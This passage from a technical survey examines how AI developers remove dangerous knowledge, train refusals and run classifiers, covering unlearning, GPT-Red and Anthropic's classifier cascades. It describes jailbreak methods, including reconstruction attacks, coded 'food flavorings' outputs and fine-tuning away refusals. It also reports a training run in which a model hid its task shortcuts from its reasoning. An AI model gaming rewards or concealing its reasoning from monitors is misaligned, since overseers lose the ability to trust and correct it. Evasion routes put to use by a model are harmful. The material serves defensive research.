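θ → θ + 2ηx(θx − y)

Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels y, so the gap between the two models is multiplied by 1 + 2ηx² at every step. If that factor is 1.1, the gap is about 117 times as wide after 50 steps. Both models have the same target, the model retrained without the forget set, and they can't both be close to it as they move further apart. Yu and colleagues prove the same thing for linear models with many parameters, where the gap in predictions on new data also grows exponentially.

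Large language models are not linear, so the study also tested Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each model learned the same four datasets in one of four orders and then unlearned one of them, a set of safety refusals. The outcomes diverged within a few steps. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama, gradient ascent worked about five times as well when the model had learned the refusals first as when it had learned them last. The harm to mathematical ability varied by more than 20% with the order.

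The theorem doesn't cover methods that also use retained data, as RMU does, or methods that prepare for removal during training, so it doesn't constrain developers who have that data or plan ahead. But it does mean that a company can't assume a method that worked on one model will give the same result on downloaded weights with an unknown training history.

### Confining a subject to removable parts

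If knowledge is hard to remove because it is spread through the weights, a developer can try to stop it spreading. Shilov and colleagues call their version selective gradient masking. They reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject, in their main experiment one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer. Training then treats three kinds of text differently:

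1. On text labelled as the unwanted subject, the model runs normally, but only the reserved part learns from it.
2. On text labelled as safe, the reserved part is switched off, so the rest of the network learns to manage without it.
3. On unlabelled text, which is most of the data, everything runs and learns as usual.

At the end, the developer sets the reserved part to zero.

The unlabelled text in the third step may contain the unwanted subject, but in practice the reserved part of the network absorbs most of that knowledge. Once this part has begun to specialise, it contributes most to processing such text and so receives most of the training signal. Shilov and colleagues measured this with a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. When 144 million Spanish tokens went unlabelled, the rest of the network learned about as much Spanish as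 an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of that number. With plain filtering, the model learns in full from every token the filter misses.

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed biology. Relearning it took 92 million tokens of biology, compared with 13 million after RMU. Filtering biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science out of the training data also raised the figure to 92 million, but the masked model kept more of what it had learned from the subjects neighbouring biology. Masking needed 5–6% more training compute to reach the same general ability. The model is tiny by current standards, and they call the work a proof of concept.

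Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, give each sensitive subject its own module, which the operator can switch on or off when the model runs. They trained models of up to 5 billion parameters, and their main test with real data used separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. This weakens the case against using removal where users need different levels of access, because an operator could give the virology module only to a vaccine laboratory. One training run replaces the five needed to produce five models with data filtering, and the results come close to those of data filtering at every size they tried. However, their relearning test was gentle, using about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used.

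Both methods require training a new model from scratch. REX, a method from Jin and colleagues, does something similar with an existing model, provided it is a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 256 experts per layer and uses eight at a time, plus one that is always on. REX copies the eight experts in each layer that are used most for dangerous text relative to general text. It then trains the copies on dangerous text and the originals on general text, and trains the router to route the two kinds of text separately. Finally, it deletes the copies and lightly applies RMU to remove any remaining dangerous knowledge.

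Removing the copies from Qwen lowered its WMDP biology score from 83.2% to 32.4%, and putting them back raised it to 80.8%. The developer therefore gets two versions from the same work, one without the copies for the public and one with them for trusted users. Fine-tuning on 250 million tokens raised the public version's score to 42.8%, while the same amount brought the RMU model back to 78.3%. The public version of another model, Intern-S2, recovered more, rising from 29.6% to 55.0%.

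For REX, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the complete model with the copies in place, so that the copies absorbed whatever it relearned about biology, and then deleted the copies. A developer can do this before release, but someone who downloads the public version doesn't have the copies, so the 42.8% doesn't measure how well the weights resist tampering by outsiders.

### Editing single facts

Sometimes a developer wants to change one fact, such as a false statement about a person, and leave the rest of the subject alone. Model editing does this by treating one of the network's weight matrices, W, as a lookup table. A vector k that stands for the subject goes in, and a vector Wk that carries the associated fact comes out. To make the table return a different vector v, the editor adds the smallest change that does the job:

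W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. The edit requires a few phrasings of the fact and a negligible amount of computation compared with any kind of training.

For any other input m, the edit shifts the output by (v − Wk) multiplied by kᵀm / kᵀk, which measures how much m overlaps with k. The output hardly changes for unrelated subjects, which have little overlap, but it changes more for subjects closely related to the edited one. Practical versions use statistics from ordinary text to reduce these side effects, but they still add up over many edits. An edit can also fail to remove a fact, because the model may still reach it from a different starting point or work it out from other facts.

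Editing is therefore a poor fit for weapons knowledge, which consists of thousands of connected facts and the skill to use them. However, one method that Xiao and colleagues tested applies the underlying idea to a whole subject. It assumes that these matrices store facts and pushes their outputs on forbidden text away from the original outputs. Used alone, it lowered the cybersecurity score to 27.3%, but relearning raised the score back to 55.8%.

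### Knowledge from outside, and knowledge with two uses

Even if knowledge is perfectly removed from a model's weights, the model can still get it from a document or search result. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions generated from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when given the abstract.

Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when the answer was in the prompt, because circuit breaking disrupts the model's processing of dangerous text regardless of its source. But no combination of defenses stopped an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied a passage containing the answer.

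The other limit is that dangerous and useful knowledge overlap, so most of the damage from removal falls in related subjects. When Jin and colleagues removed dangerous biology with REX, the ten biology and health subjects in MMLU accounted for 57–75% of the losses, though they made up only 15% of the questions. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly damages a model's ordinary knowledge of chemistry and biology. An average over MMLU's 57 subjects hides this pattern. A five-point drop in the average sounds tolerable to most customers, but a hospital would be buying a model that had lost most of those points in medicine.

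How far knowledge can be separated from reasoning ability may depend on the subject. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a 2026 statement from Thinking Machines, which develops the open-weight Inkling models, argues that much of biology rests on specific findings, such as which reagent was used, under which conditions, and what happened. A model learns these from particular documents and can't easily deduce them, so withholding the documents should work. The statement concedes that a model that reasons well enough might re-derive what the filter removed. Mythos-class models' skill with virus shells, which they weren't taught, is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

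Cybersecurity knowledge looks harder to remove. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as writing and debugging one, and no filter can drop programming from a model that companies buy to write code. REX lowered Qwen's WMDP cybersecurity score from 57.6% to 28.2% and its MMLU score by less than two points, but WMDP asks multiple-choice questions about security, and answering them is very different from building an exploit. The general tests in that comparison covered knowledge, common sense, school mathematics and following instructions, but not programming, where the damage would matter most.

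### Who ships models with knowledge removed

The clearest documented case is gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model family. OpenAI says in the model card that it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", and reused filters from GPT-4o, a closed model. Judging by the comparison with o4-mini, the filtering made little difference to gpt-oss's knowledge of biology.

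Other developers have disclosed less. Rathi and Radford write that most frontier labs do basic data filtering for safety, and they cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Shilov and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, add Anthropic to the list. O'Brien and colleagues found that no such statements give precise details of what the developer filtered, how much, by what method or with what success. Stella Biderman, who worked on that study, called the companies "incredibly secretive" in an interview with Fortune (2025) and named competition and copyright risk as reasons.

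A developer that says it filters its training data may be removing a great deal or almost nothing, and developers that don't mention filtering may be doing it too. Chen and colleagues showed in an experiment that Anthropic can filter weapons-related text, but they don't say that any Claude model on sale was trained that way. A customer who wants to rely on removal has to ask for test results from the model itself, including results after fine-tuning.

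There is even less information about unlearning. In describing how it made gpt-oss safe, OpenAI mentions only data filtering and refusal training. Thinking Machines says that reducing dangerous knowledge, whether by selecting training data or by intervening afterwards, "remains an active research question rather than an established solution". RMU can be reversed quickly, so it isn't surprising that developers don't advertise it.

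### When users hold the weights

Even weak knowledge removal can be a useful layer among several on a hosted service. With downloadable weights, removal has to work alone, because users can drop the classifiers and train the refusals away. Wallace and colleagues briefly trained gpt-oss further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. The released model had scored zero on a test about planning biological attacks because it refused to answer. After further training on biology and web browsing, it beat the human experts. Thinking Machines did a similar exercise with Inkling and concludes that refusals are not a durable safeguard for open weights.

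Removal at least forces an attacker to find the missing material and train on it. How much protection this gives depends on how much work that takes. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted fine-tuning attacks that took about 17 hours on two GPUs. That is far more than other defences withstand, but Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker with more than a million dollars to spend on computing. Nobody has shown that a filtered model would resist an attack of that size. Filtering probably stops the casual user who downloads a model and strips its refusals, and it slows down a well-funded group by an unknown amount.

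Developers of open-weight models seem to know this, because they justify their releases on other grounds. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible, found that the result was mostly weaker than its own o3 and only slightly ahead of other open models in biology, and took this into account when it decided to publish. Thinking Machines made much the same argument for Inkling. The argument works only for a model that isn't far ahead of what people can already download. A developer whose model is further ahead would need a removal method that lasts, or would have to keep the weights private. Thinking Machines suggests a middle course where customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. The developer can then monitor what they train and cut off their access, neither of which is possible after a download.

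## Training the model to refuse or answer safely

A developer that leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights has to teach the model which requests to answer in full, which to answer in part and which to decline. This usually takes two stages. The model first learns to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then writes its own and receives a score for each (reinforcement learning).

### Turning a policy into training data

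OpenAI's reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and OpenAI uses that step to teach them its safety policy. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the version of this training that went into GPT-5. Every safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has a written specification of what a safe answer may contain. OpenAI produces the example answers as follows:

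1. It adds the specification to the prompt, with an instruction to consult it before answering.
2. A reasoning model writes its reasoning and an answer with the specification in view.
3. Another model checks the answers against the specification and discards the unsafe ones.
4. OpenAI takes the specification out of the prompt and trains the new model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the user's words alone.

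The last step makes the model learn the policy, so it can reason about the rules in a live conversation without needing the policy in the prompt.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, which scored older models such as o3 on whether they had correctly complied or refused, so they learned to judge what the user seemed to want. Yuan and colleagues show how this can fail with two requests for the same electrical details of igniting a firework composition from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one outright, so someone with bad intentions could get the details by choosing the first wording.

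Models that act as agents need different training, because an agent's actions can do harm even when its final message looks harmless. For cybersecurity, OpenAI builds simulated working environments from traces of real use and trains the model to act safely in them.

### Scoring the answer instead of the request

Safe-completion training judges what the model writes, whatever the user's apparent intent. One grader gives the answer a safety score s between 0 and 1, and another gives it a helpfulness score h on the same scale. The reward is

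r = h × s

Suppose a user asks a dual-use question, and the reward for each answer is its helpfulness score h multiplied by its safety score s. A complete answer with dangerous detail might score h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal might score h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous detail might score h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. Over many such comparisons, the model learns to give the general explanation. If the scores were added rather than multiplied, a very helpful answer could get a good reward despite a severe violation.

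Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative, so the model can earn a decent reward even when it can't do any of what the user asked.

OpenAI also had to rewrite its policy on illicit behaviour. The policy used to depend on whether the user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing, and now depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. Under the new rule, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work but not a procedure. If the user states an intention to cause harm, the model should decline to give even information the policy otherwise allows.

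Yuan and colleagues compared a model trained on safe completions with one that was trained to refuse but was otherwise the same. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, the safe-completion model gave fewer unsafe answers to dual-use prompts and did about as well as the other model on the rest, except that it did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illicit activity. On a separate set of 620 biology prompts, the two models were equally safe, but the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

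Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy broadly agreed. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%.

The biggest gain in helpfulness, more than one point, came on malicious prompts. It is less impressive than it sounds because the scoring guide gave a flat refusal 1 point and a refusal with some safety advice 2, so a model trained to add advice gains a point almost automatically. Gains in this controlled comparison were small on benign and dual-use requests, which most customers care about more.

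Safe completions may do more to limit the harm when the model makes a mistake. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe biology answers, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Those two models differ in much more than their safety training, so the method can't explain the whole gap. But the controlled pair differed in the same direction, which makes sense if the model has learned to leave out detail when it is unsure.

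Researchers are also trying to get this behaviour through steering. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers the model's refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests it refuses.

It isn't clear which training stage matters most. Safe completions rely mainly on reinforcement learning, but example answers may matter more in Gemini. Google DeepMind's interpretability team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining, fine-tuned them on Google's example answers and skipped the later stages. These models answered harmful prompts and refused harmless ones at rates very close to those of the finished products. The team warns that this may not hold for other model families. For Gemini, at least, editing the examples looks like the natural first fix when refusals go wrong.

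### Training against an automated attacker

A model rewarded for resisting a fixed collection of known jailbreaks tends to learn to resist those and remain vulnerable to new ones. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to fix this with an attacker that keeps learning.

GPT-Red is a language model trained to attack other models. In each round, it receives a goal and a place to plant its text, such as a web page that the defending model will read. It tries drafts on the defender, looks at the responses and revises. Automatic checks throw out attacks that a real outsider couldn't carry out. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task. If the defender didn't have to complete the task, it could protect itself by refusing everything. Both models then update, so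 each faces a harder opponent in later rounds. GPT-Red trains against several defenders at once, which stops it from specialising in one defender's quirks.

This training mostly concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. This differs from a user asking for help with a virus. But OpenAI also used GPT-Red and similar attackers to write jailbreaks on biology, violence and cybersecurity, and it tested the GPT-6 models on a fixed set of them. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are cheaper models related to Astra. The table gives the percentage of attacks each model resisted with no classifiers running.

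| Subject of the attack | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

The jump from 5.8% to 97.3% exaggerates the improvement. The attackers wrote these prompts to break earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra's score suggests that it learned more than how to handle the attacks it was trained on.

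The comparison within the GPT-6 family is probably more useful to a customer, because a company that picks a cheaper model also gets weaker refusals in biology. Luna's scores may make it look better than it is, since OpenAI notes that some of them may reflect a general tendency to refuse, even when a request is legitimate.

### A large bill once, then almost nothing

Refusal training takes a lot of computing and human work for each new model but adds very little computing to each request. GPT-Red used about as much computing as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run for a language model. Testing requires additional computing. In one measured part of the automated attacks on Astra and its safeguards, the model under attack alone used about 200,000 GPU-hours. OpenAI also pays people to write specifications,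 devise threat scenarios and check difficult cases.

The deployed model runs without any extra component. It uses some tokens to reason about the policy, and a safe completion is longer than a one-line refusal, but both add little overhead.

If refusal training costs T and the model answers N requests before it is replaced, the training costs T / N per request. A hypothetical $10 million effort would cost a tenth of a cent per request over 10 billion requests, but a dollar per request over 10 million. Refusal training on this scale therefore suits a developer with a huge number of users. A company that rents the model gets the refusal training as part of the price, along with the developer's choice of which requests to refuse.

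The developer can reuse the prompts, graders and attackers for the next model, but has to repeat the training. OpenAI has used GPT-Red or one of its precursors in training every production model since GPT-5.2. Changing the policy also requires more training, unless changing the system prompt is enough.

### Astra's biology refusals

OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests. The training examples include real traffic, synthetic prompts and prompts built from OpenAI's threat scenarios. The following results are for the model without the classifiers.

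| Prompts | What the score counts | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Safe responses | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Dual-use | Safe responses | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| Benign | Prompts not refused | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 |

The rows need to be read together because a refusal counts as a safe response. A model that refused everything would score a perfect 1.000 in the top two rows and zero in the bottom one.

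Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, unsafe responses fell from 5.7% to 0.2% on severe prompts and from 8.9% to 3.0% on dual-use prompts. Refusals of benign prompts doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%, which OpenAI calls a slight regression. In OpenAI's wider tests, which cover many sensitive subjects, Astra refused fewer harmless requests than its predecessor, so users could see more or fewer refusals depending on the subject.

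A difference of one percentage point on benign prompts can matter when most requests are benign. Suppose a million biology requests arrive, of which 100 are severe, 9,900 are dual-use and the rest are benign. At the rates in the table, switching from Sol to Astra would prevent about 6 unsafe answers to severe requests and about 580 to dual-use ones, but Astra would also refuse about 10,900 more benign requests. The switch may still be worthwhile, because a severe failure is much worse than refusing a benign request, but nobody could tell from the scores alone.

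These rates also don't apply directly to real traffic, because the prompts come from synthetic data, attack exercises and production in proportions that OpenAI chose. Most people who ask about biology want help with topics like photosynthesis, which no version of Astra is likely to refuse. If the benign test prompts sit close to the boundary, as they should in a useful test, the true rate of over-refusal is much lower than 2.2%. The severe score could make the model look safer than it is, because a determined attacker will keep trying and adapt to each refusal.

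The table is better evidence of how the models compare with one another. An outside test by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, points in the same direction. SecureBio tested a configuration with safeguards on and judged for itself what the system should refuse. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of benign ones, down from 99%. These scores are well below those in OpenAI's table, which shows how much a refusal score depends on who writes the prompts and decides which ones the model should refuse.

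### A boundary that OpenAI can move

When OpenAI switches a high-risk account to Astra's more conservative boundary, the model restricts its help with a wider set of dual-use biology prompts. In cybersecurity, it declines most of the dual-use work that the standard policy allows.

A developer can create this kind of switch by training the model on the same request with two different correct answers, where a signal from the developer's software determines which one applies. Similarly, OpenAI trained Astra to apply stricter limits on subjects such as eating disorders and sexual content when the user is known or predicted to be under 18.

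The switch removes one of refusal training's main disadvantages, the time it takes to change. OpenAI can tighten the model's behaviour for one suspicious account without affecting other users, and restore the normal boundary if the suspicion proves wrong. But OpenAI can only choose between boundaries it has already trained, so the switch won't help if attackers start to exploit a subject that neither boundary covers.

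At the conservative setting, Astra scores 0.977 for safe completions in biology. This can't be compared directly with its normal score of 0.970 on dual-use prompts, because the stricter policy counts more answers as violations. OpenAI gives no matching figure for benign prompts, which a researcher with a wrongly flagged account would want to see. Both settings depend on the same model following its training, so a jailbreak that defeats one may well defeat the other.

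### When a penalty reaches the reasoning

A chain of thought can help a developer find out why a model refused, for example whether it applied the policy sensibly or reacted to an alarming word. But the reasoning is only useful as evidence if training hasn't taught the model to make it look good. In OpenAI's safe-completion method, the graders that set the reward receive the prompt and the final answer but not the reasoning.

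In Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to get a good score without properly doing the task) accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

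During the run, language about shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

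The experiment was about cheating on tasks, so its relevance to refusals is an inference. Still, punishing a model for thinking about a forbidden method could teach it to reveal the method without discussing it first. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic made a similar mistake in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model.

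A model's chain of thought may become less informative even without such accidents. OpenAI found that Astra can control what it writes there better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating.

### Where trained refusals give way

Long conversations are difficult because the harmful purpose may never appear in a single message. OpenAI tests Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intention becomes clear only from the whole exchange. Astra did better than earlier models. OpenAI also tested it with a separate system that combines warning signs from several conversations.

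Attackers can use the extra turns to learn from each refusal. OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test accounts for this by passing a model only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. This standard is harsh, because a model that had a 98.2% chance of resisting each attempt, independently of the others, would resist all of 50 attempts only about 40% of the time. Astra improved on its predecessors in this test too, against attackers quite different from those in its training.

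Refusals can also be weaker in some languages than in others. When a language has few safety examples in the training data, refusals in that language depend on what the model carries over from languages with many. The biology table gives one score for all prompts, so a company whose customers write in Swahili or Bengali can't tell from it how well Astra refuses in those languages and has to run its own tests.

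A newer model isn't always safer. GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than GPT-5.5 on both severe and dual-use biology prompts, while its refusals of benign prompts fell from 8.3% to 1.1%. Most likely, OpenAI made the model more willing to answer requests in general, including some dangerous ones. Astra then regained the lost safety but became slightly less helpful. Because every training run can change which requests a model refuses, a deployer should repeat its own refusal tests before switching versions, even if the new model is better at everything else.

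Customers can lose the refusals by fine-tuning the model. The gpt-oss experiment showed how completely someone can remove them on purpose, but ordinary customisation can also weaken them. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the refusal behaviour, and a company's examples of good customer service include few requests that the model should refuse. The developer's published refusal scores were measured before those changes, so the customer needs to test the fine-tuned version as a new model. A developer that offers fine-tuning through its API can also keep running its classifiers on the fine-tuned model, since the customer's training doesn't alter them.

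## Running classifiers alongside the model

A classifier has its own training data, so a developer can build it, adjust it or replace it without changing the model it protects. Anthropic has published the most detailed account of this approach in two papers, from 2025 and 2026.

### From written rules to a threshold

The method in *Constitutional Classifiers* turns a policy into a working filter in four steps:

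1. Rules. The developer writes a "constitution", a list of forbidden and allowed kinds of content in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. The allowed list includes school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals.
2. Examples. A language model without refusal training writes requests for every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model invents new attacks.
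3. Training. The developer fine-tunes a language model to tell harmful examples from harmless ones, and adds ordinary requests from contractors so that it also learns what innocent users write.
4. Threshold. The trained classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses the score at which the system blocks.

The list of allowed uses matters as much as the list of forbidden ones, because without it the classifier tends to treat the whole subject as dangerous. When Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, it described the benign uses in detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks dropped by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

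Synthetic examples need no hand labelling because the developer knows which rule it asked the model to illustrate. But invented conversations may differ from real ones, and that kind of difference is the suspected reason Anthropic's pretraining filter failed.

Anthropic first decided how many false blocks it would accept, then set the classifiers' thresholds. On WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the classifiers were allowed to raise the share of blocked multi-turn requests by at most half a percentage point. Within that limit and two similar ones, the researchers chose the pair of input and output thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks.

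The threshold can matter more than the design of the classifier. Alfano and colleagues tested their cybersecurity probe for Reflection AI's Beam model at two thresholds. The probe caught 65.0% of the harmful passages in the test set when the threshold was set to flag at most 1% of harmless validation conversations, and 93.1% when that limit was 5%. Many of the harmless conversations were difficult, and the flag rates on ordinary coding sessions were only 0.09% and 0.56%, respectively.

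A developer also has to decide whether to label whole conversations or the passages within them. Alfano and colleagues split each conversation into passages and had a judge model answer a fixed series of policy questions about each one. They left a passage unlabelled if the answers were inconclusive. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a probe trained on these labels scored 0.90 at picking out harmful requests, while the same probe trained on one label per conversation scored 0.64. The probe trained on conversation labels was slightly better at detecting which conversations contained any harm at all (0.958 against 0.947). Conversation labels are therefore enough for a deployer that ends the session after any alarm, but not for one that wants to stop a single harmful step and let the rest continue.

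### What each kind of classifier misses

An input classifier can block a request before the model starts to respond, but it has to predict what the response will contain. Attackers exploit this by scattering pieces of a forbidden question through harmless material, such as the functions of a program, and telling the model to put them together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* calls this a reconstruction attack.

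An output-only classifier can look for dangerous content however the attacker phrased the request, because a useful answer has to contain that content. It fails when the answer is in coded language. In Anthropic's tests, attackers had the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings", and the resulting text seemed to be about cooking to a classifier that didn't have the attackers' instruction as input.

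Using both closes many of the gaps. In the 2025 paper, the researchers replayed a sample of prompts from people they had paid to attack the system. About 14% succeeded against a model with only its refusal training, 2% against the model with an input classifier added, and 0.5% against the model with both input and output classifiers. Even a model with no safety training gave a sufficiently detailed answer to only 16% of these prompts, because many attackers had reworded their questions so heavily that they were no longer asking for the dangerous details.

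An attacker can hide the question from the input classifier and the answer from the output classifier in the same exchange. An exchange classifier is harder to evade this way because it checks both together. It scores the prompt first, then the answer as it is generated, a batch of tokens at a time. Like the input and output classifiers, it misses a task spread over several accounts.

Disguising a request and its answer can also make the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answers 74.2% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Under two attacks that broke up the request and obscured the answer, it scored 49% and 32.3%. A drop like that would hurt an attacker who needs reliable laboratory advice, but the gap between the two scores suggests that a cleverer disguise could reduce accuracy less.

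### The 2025 classifiers

The 2025 paper describes two systems whose results are easy to confuse. The first was a prototype that 183 active participants attacked for an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak. It also refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it unusable in a product.

For the second system, the researchers lengthened the list of allowed content, reset the thresholds and used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the classifier. In an automated test, 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers running. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

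That last figure is uncertain because it comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations. It represents about 19 extra refusals, and the increase wasn't statistically significant. Refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, but this is hard to see in an average over all traffic. The 4.4% is also weak evidence of how well the classifiers resist patient human attackers. When Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week, one participant found a universal jailbreak.

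### The 2026 system, part by part

The 2026 paper starts from the exchange classifier, which replaced the separate input and output classifiers. This classifier roughly halved the rate at which attackers found serious weaknesses, but it needed 50% more compute than the pair because a Haiku-sized model now read all the output instead of a smaller one.

Anthropic reduced the cost with a cascade, in which a cheap classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a better classifier. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first stage escalates a fraction f of traffic, then

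expected cost = c₁ + f × c₂

In Anthropic's first cascade, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. With c₂ set to 1, the expected compute is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, less than half of what running the second stage on everything would use. The single exchange classifier used 5.4 times as much compute as the whole system, but only part of that saving came from the cascade, because a newer classifier model and better-optimised software had already cut the second stage's compute to a third.

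The first stage only passes suspicious exchanges to the second, so it can raise many false alarms without annoying users. But the second stage never checks an attack that the first one misses. If the first stage catches 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 93%. Anthropic therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of its known attacks.

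The first stage accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43, so reducing its compute would save far more than escalating less traffic. Anthropic replaced the first stage with a linear activation probe. For a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, a probe that reads every layer takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many. With c₁ near zero and 5.5% of traffic escalated, the expected compute falls to about 0.055, an eighth of what it was.

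A probe that works on streaming text is tricky to train. Each training exchange has one label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph towards 50%, although nothing in it is harmful. Anthropic made two changes. It averaged the raw score over the last 16 tokens, which stops one odd word from setting off an alarm, and it weighted each token's contribution to the training loss by

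weight of token t = exp(zₜ) / (sum of exp(z) over all tokens)

where zₜ is the averaged score at token t. If the opening of a harmful answer has a score of −4 and the dangerous part a score of 3, a token in the opening gets about a thousandth of the weight of a token in the dangerous part. The probe can therefore call the opening harmless without being penalised for it. In a harmless exchange, the same rule gives most of the weight to the probe's worst false alarm. That suits streaming, where a single alarm cuts off everything after it.

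On recorded jailbreaks, this probe did better than the old first stage and almost as well as the Haiku 4.5 classifier used as the second stage. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests, so it is better suited to escalating requests than to blocking them.

Kramár and colleagues found that existing probes that worked on short prompts did badly on long ones. The simple average described earlier can cause this because a harmful passage of 200 tokens makes up only 0.2% of a 100,000-token prompt and barely changes the mean. One of the Gemini designs instead averages over short windows and keeps the highest average. A better design alone wasn't enough, so the researchers also had to train on varied data.

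The last component is an ensemble. When the probe escalates an exchange, Anthropic doesn't discard the probe's score but combines it with the second classifier's:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Averaging the scores of a probe and a text classifier helps most when they make different mistakes. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the Haiku classifier's than a second text classifier's did, though all three were trained on the same kind of data. Kramár and colleagues at Google similarly found that pairing a probe with a prompted language model gave the best accuracy while using little compute.

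The 2026 paper compares the four systems by their high-risk vulnerabilities. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing, as a share of what the last-generation classifiers used | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Production requests refused |
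|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production system: probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the old classifiers' computing, not the model's. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the new classifiers' computing at roughly 1% of the model's if the system ran on Claude Opus 4 traffic. The two figures are consistent, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is about 0.8%, although the old and new classifiers protected different models.

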